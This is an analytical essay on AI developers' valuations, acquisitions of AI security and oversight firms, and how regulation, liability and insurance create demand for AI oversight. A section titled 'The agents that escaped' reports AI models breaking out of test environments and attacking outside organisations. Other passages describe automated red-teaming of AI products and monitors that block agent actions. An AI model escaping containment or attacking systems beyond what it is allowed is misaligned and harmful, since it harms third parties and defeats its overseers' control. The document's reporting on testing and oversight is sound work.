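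A few good years therefore cannot justify these valuations. Investors need developers to hold their margins into the late 2030s and beyond, long after today's shortage is likely to end. If the later years are worth only half as much, OpenAI needs $2.17 trillion in year ten and Anthropic $2.39 trillion. A higher valuation also raises the requirement. At its listing value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need about $2.3 trillion in year ten in the reference case.

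Rolfes calculates that a $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40–50%. On Peterson's reference path, Anthropic's revenue would be about $186 billion after four years. Rolfes's figure is higher because he assumes that growth slows to 3% after 2030, whereas Peterson allows another six years of rapid growth. Both models depend on developers keeping their pricing power, and neither includes evidence that they will.

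### Prices, open models and switching

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions was falling about 40-fold a year. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months on average. Both estimates predate this year's models, and the lag may have changed since.

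Barclays reports that developers have raised their list prices for API access, while models use fewer tokens to complete a task. A customer can pay more per token but less per finished job, so token prices are a poor guide to pricing power.

Data from Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to different models, show the opposite problem, with OpenAI's usage growing much faster than its revenue. Peterson notes that OpenAI's token volume there nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. The average price of a token fell by around 40% in a month, probably because customers moved to cheaper OpenAI models or used more of the kinds of token that cost less.

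Peterson cites research by Demirer and colleagues showing that some customers also move to a cheaper host when several companies offer the same open-weight model. This is close to the commodity case because the model is identical, so it is weaker evidence of whether a company would replace Claude with GPT-6.

Leads at the frontier have been brief. Rolfes reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Rolfes expected such leads to shrink by half in six to twelve months, but thought that customers who had built Claude into their systems would stay. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI regained momentum in the following quarter with new models and aggressive price cuts, and that its enterprise revenue doubled.

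Anthropic's customers did not leave in large numbers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier, and net revenue retention was still about 900%. But customers had spent so little a year earlier that one could have moved half its work to OpenAI over the summer and still have spent several times as much on Claude as in 2025. These figures fit a market where customers keep accounts with several developers and shift new work to whichever is best or cheapest. Developers in that position have some pricing power, but they can lose it when a competitor offers a better or cheaper model.

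### Shortage or lasting pricing power

The computing shortage that discourages developers from undercutting one another also raises their costs. Tunguz reports that Anthropic paid as much as $13 an hour for a single chip at short notice. CoreWeave's chief executive said that some of its capacity was selling for more than $40 million per megawatt a year, and that new four- and five-year contracts were moving to $20–25 million. CoreWeave's existing contracts average about $9 million.

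When the shortage ends, prices and costs should both fall, and developers' margins will depend on which falls faster. Suppose a developer charges $100 for some work and spends $58 on computing, as Anthropic did on average in the third quarter. If computing becomes a third cheaper, that cost drops to about $39. A developer with lasting pricing power could still charge $100 and have $61 left for staff and everything else. If competition also cut the price by a third, to $67, the developer would have only $28 left. Barclays expects margins to fall as competition grows and more capacity arrives.

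Long contracts for computing capacity could make prices fall further. In the hospital example, developers stopped cutting prices at the $20 running cost, most of which is computing. A developer with idle capacity under a contract it can't cancel must pay for that computing anyway, so it can cut its price to the few dollars of remaining cost before it loses money on a sale. If several developers have ordered too much capacity at once, prices could collapse as bandwidth prices did after the fibre boom.

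| What to watch as capacity grows | Sign of lasting pricing power | Sign that the shortage held prices up |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a job compared with its computing cost | Costs fall faster than prices | Prices fall at least as fast as costs |
| A model's price after a rival matches it | Customers keep paying more for it | The price falls within months |
| Discounts to large customers | They stay small when developers have idle capacity | They grow as developers try to fill it |
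| Spending on training | It shrinks as a share of revenue while the developer keeps its customers | Cutting it costs the developer its customers |

Anthropic's $600 million in discounts was about 3.5% of what the quarter's revenue would have been without them, which gives a baseline for later quarters. A similar percentage after its cheaper long-term capacity arrives would be good evidence for the developers' view. Barclays expects large new AI data centres to start operating from 2028, so the shortage could still explain much of the profit in any quarter before then.

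## Whether oversight is a business of its own or a feature of larger products

If oversight is becoming the scarce asset in AI, the companies that supply it should be worth a lot. Since 2024, security companies have bought many of the startups that test and monitor AI systems, usually for a few hundred million dollars each. Those prices are high for young firms with small sales but tiny compared with the value of the model developers.

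An acquisition doesn't show whether oversight is profitable, because the new owner can either sell the product separately for its own revenue or include it in a larger subscription at no extra charge.

### What buyers have paid

Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which the research firm published in 2025, lists eight purchases over about 18 months.

| Buyer | AI security firm | Price |
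|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million (estimate) |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million |
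| **Total** | | **$2.55–2.60 billion** |

The buying continued in 2026, and two model developers joined in.

| 2026 | Buyer | Firm | What the firm's products do | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Varonis | AllTrue.ai | Monitor AI systems and document compliance | $126–150 million |
| February | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Block risky software and AI tools on staff computers | $400 million |
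| March | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Test models and agents for weaknesses | Not disclosed |
| June | SailPoint | Entro | Secure the accounts that agents and other software use | $200 million |
| July | Cyera | Oasis | Secure the accounts that agents and other software use | $1 billion |
| October | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Protect sensitive data while an AI system uses it | Not disclosed |
| November | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | Test and monitor agents; simulate attacks on them | $495 million |
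| December | F5 | Zenity | Track agents and block forbidden actions | $700 million |
| **Total** | | | | **about $2.9 billion** |

Together the two lists come to about $5.5 billion. Many of the prices are press estimates, and some conflict. SecurityWeek (2026) values the AllTrue deal at $150 million, while Momentum Cyber, which advises companies on such sales, puts it at $126 million. The total also includes Koi, Entro (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*) and Oasis (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*), which protect ordinary software as well as AI. Without those three, the total falls to about $3.9 billion.

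The $5.5 billion is 0.2% of the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $2.75 trillion. The AI deals are also small compared with other deals in the security industry. In March 2026 Google completed its purchase of the cloud security company Wiz for $32 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), and in November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion.

Relative to their sales, oversight firms may be priced about as highly as model developers. F5 is buying Zenity for $700 million and expects it to add $20 million to F5's revenue this financial year (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*). The deal may not close until April, so the $20 million could be only about half a year of sales. In that case, F5 is paying about 17 times Zenity's annual revenue. If the $20 million is closer to a full year's revenue, F5 is paying about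 35 times. Anthropic's listing price was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. This is only one deal, but it suggests that oversight firms are worth little in total because they sell little, and that buyers expect their sales to grow about as much as investors expect developers' sales to.

F5 cut its earnings forecast for the year by 4.1%. It expects the work of combining the two companies' technology to reduce its margins, and doesn't expect them to grow again until its 2029 financial year.

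A comparison of total values also leaves out several things:

- **Young firms.** Founders who sell early receive a price for a business that has barely started. Koi was less than two years old and had raised $48 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks acquires file security startup Koi for reported $400M* (2026).
- **Firms that did not sell.** A list of acquisitions omits the startups that failed and those that preferred to stay independent, including some of the most valuable.
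- **Oversight inside larger companies.** Cloud companies, security companies and developers all build controls themselves, and their accounts rarely show what customers pay for them.

### Promptfoo

Ian Webster led the team that built AI products at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. Existing security tools could not test whether an AI product would make unauthorized promises or reveal private data to someone who asked in the right way. He wrote a testing tool on nights and weekends and published it as free, open-source software. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it.

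Promptfoo automatically attacks a customer's AI product by sending it messages through the same chat window or API as real users. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to design the next attack. This lets developers find weaknesses before release.

Promptfoo raised about $23 million in total, including $18.4 million in July 2025. That round reportedly valued it at $86 million, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. It had more than 125,000 users at the time, so the valuation came to about $690 per user. By March 2026, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month, according to the founders, Webster and D'Angelo. Their *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* also reports that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. The company had 23 employees.

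A quarter of the Fortune 500 is at least 125 companies, but only a little over 30 of them were running Promptfoo's enterprise platform in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Some of the difference is probably growth over eight months. The rest is probably because the larger figure includes any company where even one team uses the free tool.

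OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026 without giving a price, so we don't know whether Promptfoo's value rose along with its use. The $86 million valuation shows that a tool can spread widely without becoming very valuable. Promptfoo gave away its main product and rivals could read the code, so by the three-part test from the first section, it was easy to copy and customers could do without the paid version. But Promptfoo reached so many developers because the product was free, and charging from the start might have left it with few users and no extra revenue.

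OpenAI can profit from Promptfoo even if it never charges for the tests. It is building the tool into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Frontier's early customers include Uber and the insurer State Farm. OpenAI (2026) plans to make automated testing a "native part" of the platform, along with reports that document each test. If a company refuses to use untested agents, OpenAI gains an agent customer by supplying the tests.

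The purchase also gave OpenAI control of a widely used tool that tests OpenAI's own models. OpenAI could take longer to support competitors' models, or neglect attacks that work well against its own. Customers would struggle to notice, because a weak test and a safe model both produce a report with few problems. Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, and they now have a reason to look for another tool.

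The founders promised to keep the code open and to continue supporting many developers' models. Open code is a real protection, since outsiders can inspect the attacks and could continue the project without OpenAI. TinyFish, an AI vendor, doubts that this is enough. It argues in its newsletter that Promptfoo's "neutrality was the product", and that the project's 248 contributors and corporate users would be much harder to reproduce than its code. It also points out that the default grader, the model that decides whether an attack succeeded, already runs on GPT-5. A customer who tests an OpenAI product with that default is therefore using one OpenAI model to judge another.

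### Bundling

A large security company has an advantage over a specialist even if its monitoring is no better. Suppose a hospital and a bank are each considering a general security suite and an agent monitor, and supplying software to one more customer costs almost nothing. The table shows the most each buyer would pay per employee for each product.

| Customer | Security suite | Agent monitor | Both together |
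|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Bank | $100 | $20 | $120 |

If the company sells the products separately, its best price for the suite is $80, which both customers will pay. It can sell the monitor to both for $20 each or only to the hospital for $40. Either way it collects $200. If it sells only a bundle at $120, both customers buy and it collects $240. It earns the extra $40 because the two customers value the parts differently but value the bundle equally.

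The bundle also lowers what an independent vendor can charge. Suppose a specialist's monitor is better than the bundled one, and the hospital would have paid up to $50 for it when it had no monitor. Once it has the bundled monitor, it will pay at most $10 for the improvement. Negotiating another contract and connecting another product to its systems could easily use up that $10.

Forrester says bundling will benefit customers, who will get AI controls in the security products they already have instead of assembling separate tools, but it warns that integration takes time. It also advises customers to ask whether their suppliers will bundle AI security or charge for it, so even a firm that advises buyers did not know how much revenue would still come from selling AI security separately.

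### Copying a supplier or buying it

A platform can often see which outside tools its customers use and then build its own versions. The cost of building one, including profit lost to the delay, limits what the platform will pay to acquire a specialist. Suppose a security company could build an agent monitor for $100 million but would lose $200 million in profit while customers waited. It should pay up to $300 million for a startup that already has one. AI coding tools lower this limit because they make software cheaper and faster to copy.

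Forrester thinks buyers wanted skilled staff, a quicker route to market, and above all to avoid being the only large security company without an AI product. Startups had reason to sell because customers' security budgets were tight and a small firm could not easily meet each country's rules on where its staff and data had to be.

The platforms have also had to buy specialist companies more than once. F5 already owned CalypsoAI, but its technology did not cover several uses of AI that customers wanted to secure, so it agreed to buy Zenity for almost four times what it had paid for CalypsoAI. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike bought Pangea for $260 million and then Fiddler and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler. These purchases suggest that keeping up with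 changes in AI is harder than copying a finished product. As long as that remains true, new specialists can find buyers, though few may have time to grow into large companies.

Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects larger products to absorb some kinds of oversight more readily than others. He predicts in an interview, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), that scanning models for flaws and listing an AI system's components will become features of other products. He thinks stand-alone detection of prompt injection (hidden instructions that trick a model) is "on borrowed time" because network gateways and model developers will provide it.

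Care expects the lasting category to be software that decides what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while the agent is working. He compares it with the market for payment fraud detection, which began with separate tools that each covered part of the problem, and no department had a budget for all of it. The market grew once buyers wanted one system to combine the signals and decide on each payment as it happened.

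Zenity already does some of this for agents. It maps the agents in a company's network, logs which tools and data each can reach, and checks every action against the customer's rules. If an agent breaks a rule, Zenity can block the action or shut the agent down. But F5 is buying Zenity, so even if Care is right about which products will last, the companies that created them may not stay independent.

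### Making oversight cheap to sell more AI

Model developers have another reason to build oversight into their own products. When customers need two products together, the seller of one gains if the other becomes cheaper. This is why Google gave Android away to phone makers.

Suppose a hospital will pay $100 a month for a supervised agent and nothing for an unsupervised one. If an outside firm charges $20 for monitoring, the agent's developer can charge at most $80. If the developer can provide adequate monitoring itself for $5, it can charge the full $100 and keep $95 before its other costs, which is $15 more than before, and the outside firm loses its customer.

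Developers may therefore want oversight to be plentiful and almost free. Sales of oversight products could then stay low even as the amount of oversight grows. But developers gain only from checks that help sell their products, so they have less reason to provide checks that customers don't ask for or that might persuade customers to use less AI.

OpenAI also seems to want security revenue for its own sake. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that the company is trying to build a substantial cybersecurity business and was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced tools in early 2026 that look for security flaws in code. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a purchase that fits the complementary motive better,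 because companies with sensitive data will buy more AI if they trust the system with it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers sell some controls as part of the model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

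Anthropic here both restricts what most customers can do with the model and decides which organisations may work under different restrictions. An outside vendor could not easily take over either kind of oversight, because Anthropic runs the model and controls who has access. Customers pay for the model and its safeguards together, so none of Anthropic's revenue is labelled as payment for oversight. The safeguards could still be very valuable if they let the company sell the public a powerful model that it would otherwise have to restrict.

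Safeguards of this kind don't replace a customer's own monitoring. Fable's protections are meant to stop people from using the model to cause serious harm, so they would not detect a hospital's billing agent charging the wrong patient. An independent firm could also test whether the safeguards work, and it would have more reason than Anthropic to question them in public.

### The companies that remain independent

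Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, has the highest published valuation of the independent oversight companies discussed here. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). That valuation is higher than any price in the two acquisition tables.

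OpenAI later considered paying much more. Over the summer, while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* puts the possible price above $5 billion, nearly as much as all the acquisitions in the tables combined. These were only talks, but they are good evidence that rare technical skill can fetch a high price when a developer urgently needs it. If OpenAI had bought the company, any later profit from that skill would have gone to a model developer.

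HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems while they run, raised $100 million in September 2026 to expand into securing coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Investors are therefore still willing to fund an independent vendor while large security companies are acquiring others. Neither HiddenLayer's revenue nor Goodfire's is public, so their funding reflects investors' hopes more than product sales. Some of the best-known evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, are non-profits and have no valuation.

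Money for new competitors is available but limited. Care cites figures for the whole cybersecurity industry in the third quarter of 2026, when total funding rose by about half but the number of deals fell. Startups raised $1.16 billion in 62 early rounds, an average of about $19 million each. Anthropic spent $1.16 billion on computing roughly every 11 days in the same quarter.

### What an independent checker can offer

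Many companies use models from several developers. A monitor that covers only OpenAI's agents is of little use to a bank that also runs agents on Claude and Gemini, because the bank will want one set of rules and one record of what every agent did. This gives neutral startups an advantage over developers, but not over CrowdStrike or F5, which can also monitor all of those agents. The use of several models is therefore a reason to expect oversight to stay separate from model developers, but not to expect today's startups to stay independent.

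Conflicts of interest are a better argument for full independence. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its own model may lose sales by reporting it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A security company that depends on a developer for sales or technical access may also hesitate to criticise that developer.

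On 16 November, OpenAI announced that independent assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules on publication, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". On the same day, Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*, covered the report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire and had discussed a sale with it. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is also an investor in Goodfire, as the startup disclosed when it announced an earlier funding round.

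Developers could also check each other. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company has the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to look hard for them. But rivals may be unwilling to share enough access, and both would benefit from a standard they could easily meet. If such agreements became common, independent testers would lose some of their most important customers.

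Older industries have had similar problems. Identity management, which controls who can log in to what, is the closest technical comparison. Audit and credit rating are closer comparisons for the problem of trust.

| Industry | Who relies on the work | Who pays | What happened to independent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity management | Mainly the customer | The customer | Okta stayed independent although Microsoft bundles a rival product; Palo Alto Networks bought CyberArk |
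| Audit | Investors and lenders | The company under audit | Four firms came to audit most large listed companies |
| Credit rating | Investors | Usually the borrower | Three agencies came to dominate a very profitable business |

Identity management shows that a security function can support large independent companies for many years, even when platforms offer their own version. CyberArk was more than two decades old when Palo Alto Networks bought it for $25 billion (Fintool, 2026), more than four times the total for all the AI security firms in the tables. A security company can therefore have many profitable years on its own before selling to a platform, although most AI security startups have sold much earlier.

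Auditors and rating agencies have lasted because people outside the companies they assess rely on their judgement. An investor gains little from accounts that only the company has checked, however good the check. But formal independence has not always been enough. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and American law later restricted such arrangements. Borrowers paid the agencies that gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

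AI assessors could come under the same pressure if developers can choose and replace them. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if no developer owns a stake in it. Independence is also worth less when no outside party relies on the result. A hospital testing an agent for its own use mainly needs an accurate test, and may be content with one that came free with the agent. An insurer deciding whether to cover that hospital has a much stronger reason to pay for a tester that neither the hospital nor the developer controls.

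## Who can be made to pay for oversight

A hospital may be satisfied with a free test of its AI agent, but it can't make a regulator, a court or an insurer accept the result. When one of them insists on a better check, oversight becomes a condition of doing business, and the rules then largely determine who profits.

| Source of pressure | Who has to pay | Who may supply the oversight | Must the supplier be independent? |
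|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Model developer | The developer, plus outside evaluators in many cases | Yes, for the outside evaluations |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Company that puts the system on the market | Usually that company itself | Only for a few kinds of system |
| US early access to frontier models | Developer, through delays and extra safeguards | Government agencies | The tester is a public body |
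| California's frontier AI law | Model developer | The developer's own staff | No |
| Liability | Whoever a court might hold responsible | Anyone whose evidence would persuade the court | No, but it helps |
| Insurance | Policyholder | Testers the insurer accepts | If the insurer insists |
| Procurement | Vendor | Assessors the buyer accepts | If the buyer insists |
| Financial audit | Listed company | An accounting firm the company chooses | Yes |

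### European rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to identify the serious harms those models could cause and take steps to limit them. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

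The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. A fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which had reached $33.3 billion by September, so the maximum would be at least $1 billion. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every nine days in the third quarter. An order to withdraw a model could cost far more.

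Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a developer must test the model and also appoint outside evaluators that do not depend on it financially and are not under its control. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire could therefore make it harder for Goodfire to qualify as an evaluator of Claude.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exemption weakens the evaluators' bargaining power. Christoph notes that very few people are qualified to assess frontier models, which would normally let them charge a lot. But if no qualified evaluator is available, the developer can release the model anyway, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

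### The agents that escaped

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first serious test of these rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

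Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Act creates demand for checks on models that customers can use, but not for containing models during tests, when both incidents happened.

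A ruling against the developers would raise spending on oversight, but it might not create much business for outside firms either. Developers could build stronger containment themselves and spend most of the money on their own staff and computers. The code calls for outside security reviews only when a developer's own expertise is inadequate.

### Other AI systems in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These rules could create a much larger market because they apply to thousands of ordinary companies. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can assess most of the systems with the 2027 deadline themselves, according to a guide by the compliance publisher Standard Intelligence.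 They may buy software to help with the paperwork, but they don't need an outside auditor.

Some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can require an outside assessment. If the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, the Commission will assign the assessment to an approved testing body, which the company will pay directly. The company therefore cannot choose a lenient assessor. This makes assessors more independent than the code requires for frontier models, but the rule applies to far fewer products.

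### The American government as tester

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers could voluntarily submit those models for government review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

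The order rules out any mandatory licence. The legal website Just Security argued that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

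Before restoring access, Anthropic added a filter against a hacking technique that Amazon had described in a report. Anthropic says the filter blocks it more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless programming requests more often than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export controls. It got approval for a broad launch in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that these events amount to licensing. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in October.

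This system makes developers pay for oversight without creating many customers for private evaluators. Government agencies do the testing, and developers bear the cost of delayed sales and extra safeguards. Because the standard is secret, an outside company cannot credibly promise that its product will meet it. The arrangement may also favour established developers, which have the staff and contacts to negotiate a release.

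### State laws

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to hire any.

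New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A company cannot report an incident it failed to notice, so deadlines like this create demand for monitoring and record-keeping, although a developer can do this work itself.

### Liability and procurement

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to pay for prevention. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured person will be able to claim against the software's maker without proving negligence.

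A company wants evidence that it acted carefully, and a log from an independent firm may be more convincing than its own, although courts do not usually tell companies which monitor to buy. Contracts also affect who buys oversight. If a developer's contract with a hospital caps the developer's liability, the hospital bears more of the loss and has more reason to pay for oversight.

Large buyers can set more specific requirements. US federal agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security review called FedRAMP. In the traditional version, the vendor hires an accredited assessor that has not advised it on the same system. The assessors get steady work, but the vendor often gains more, since approval lets it sell to agencies that unapproved rivals cannot sell to. Under a similar rule for AI agents, oversight could be valuable mainly because it lets vendors sell their agents.

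Governments do not always use their purchasing power to push for more safeguards. The Center for American Progress describes a long dispute in which the Department of Defense has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The group links this to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems.

### Why insurers like small losses

An insurer can require customers to test and monitor their AI before it sells them a policy, and it can charge them less when the controls work. To do so, it needs to know how likely a loss is and how many customers could have one at the same time.

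Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI agents. Each has a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. In one case the errors are unrelated. In the other, every company uses the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a single flaw causes a loss at all of them.

| | Unrelated errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Claims in most years | $4–6 million | Nothing |
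| Claims in a disaster | Rarely much above $6 million | $500 million |

The insurer can charge each company a little over $500 if their errors are unrelated. If the companies share a flaw, the insurer must have $500 million available. Should investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, it must collect $50 million on top of the $5 million in average claims. Each policy then costs about $5,500, even though the average loss is the same.

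The insurer also learns much less about the disaster. In the first case, it sees about 100 claims a year and can correct its prices quickly. In the second, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in ten years, and still a 60% chance if the true risk were five times as high. After ten years without a disaster, it would therefore have little evidence about whether to charge $5,500 or far more.

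AI resembles the second case when many companies depend on a few models. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

### AI insurance so far

In late 2025 three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from certain policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

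Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. This kind of policy suits measurable failures, such as a chatbot's accuracy dropping from 95% to 85%. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, less than 1% of what it spent that year.

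The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. To be certified, a company has an outside auditor check its controls, and its agents go through repeated technical tests. Insurers can use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. The standard's owner could charge a high price if many insurers accepted no other standard, but not if they accepted several.

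Cyber insurers have already made one security control, multi-factor authentication, nearly compulsory. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many refused to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. More companies then used the control, but no single supplier could charge much for it because many companies sold it and Microsoft included it in larger products. Insurers could also come to require AI monitoring, and competition and bundling could keep its price low too.

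Governments may have to require insurance against the rarest disasters and absorb part of the risk. American law requires the operator of a large nuclear reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance and to contribute to an industry fund after a serious accident. It also limits the industry's total liability. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so insurers have the most influence over risks they can price, such as billing errors and bad refunds, and the least over catastrophes.

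### What happened to financial auditors

Financial audit is the best-known example of a lasting market for oversight created by law. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 led to a requirement that public companies have independent accountants check their accounts, so demand no longer depended on whether managers thought an audit was useful. The four largest accounting firms had combined revenue of about $212 billion in their 2024 financial years, roughly a third of it from audit and related work.

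Each audit fee was still small compared with the client's business. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for audit work in 2000, or 2.6% of its reported profit of $979 million, and another $27 million for consulting and other services. KPMG earned £29 million from auditing the British construction company Carillion over 19 years, or about £1.5 million a year, and approved its accounts every year. Carillion reported a profit of about £147 million in 2016 and collapsed in January 2018.

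Andersen's audit fee was about 0.025% of Enron's revenue. The same share of Anthropic's $68 billion in annualised revenue would be $17 million, which Anthropic spends on computing in about four hours. Enron's revenue was inflated, so this percentage may be too low, but ten times as much would still be only $170 million a year. An audit mandate could therefore support several specialist firms without taking much of the developers' profit.

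A mandate can also create more business for other suppliers than for the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required large public companies to have auditors examine their internal controls as well as their accounts. Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found that the requirement had cost them an average of $4.36 million in the first year. Of that, $1.30 million went to the auditors and the rest went to the companies' own staff and to outside consultants and software. Spending on AI oversight could divide in a similar way, with more going to the tools and staff that prepare a company for inspection than to the inspector.

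The client still chooses the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice from managers to a committee of independent directors, but a strict auditor can lose a client it might otherwise keep for decades. KPMG and its predecessors audited General Electric for more than a century before the company replaced them.

### Scrutiny or paperwork

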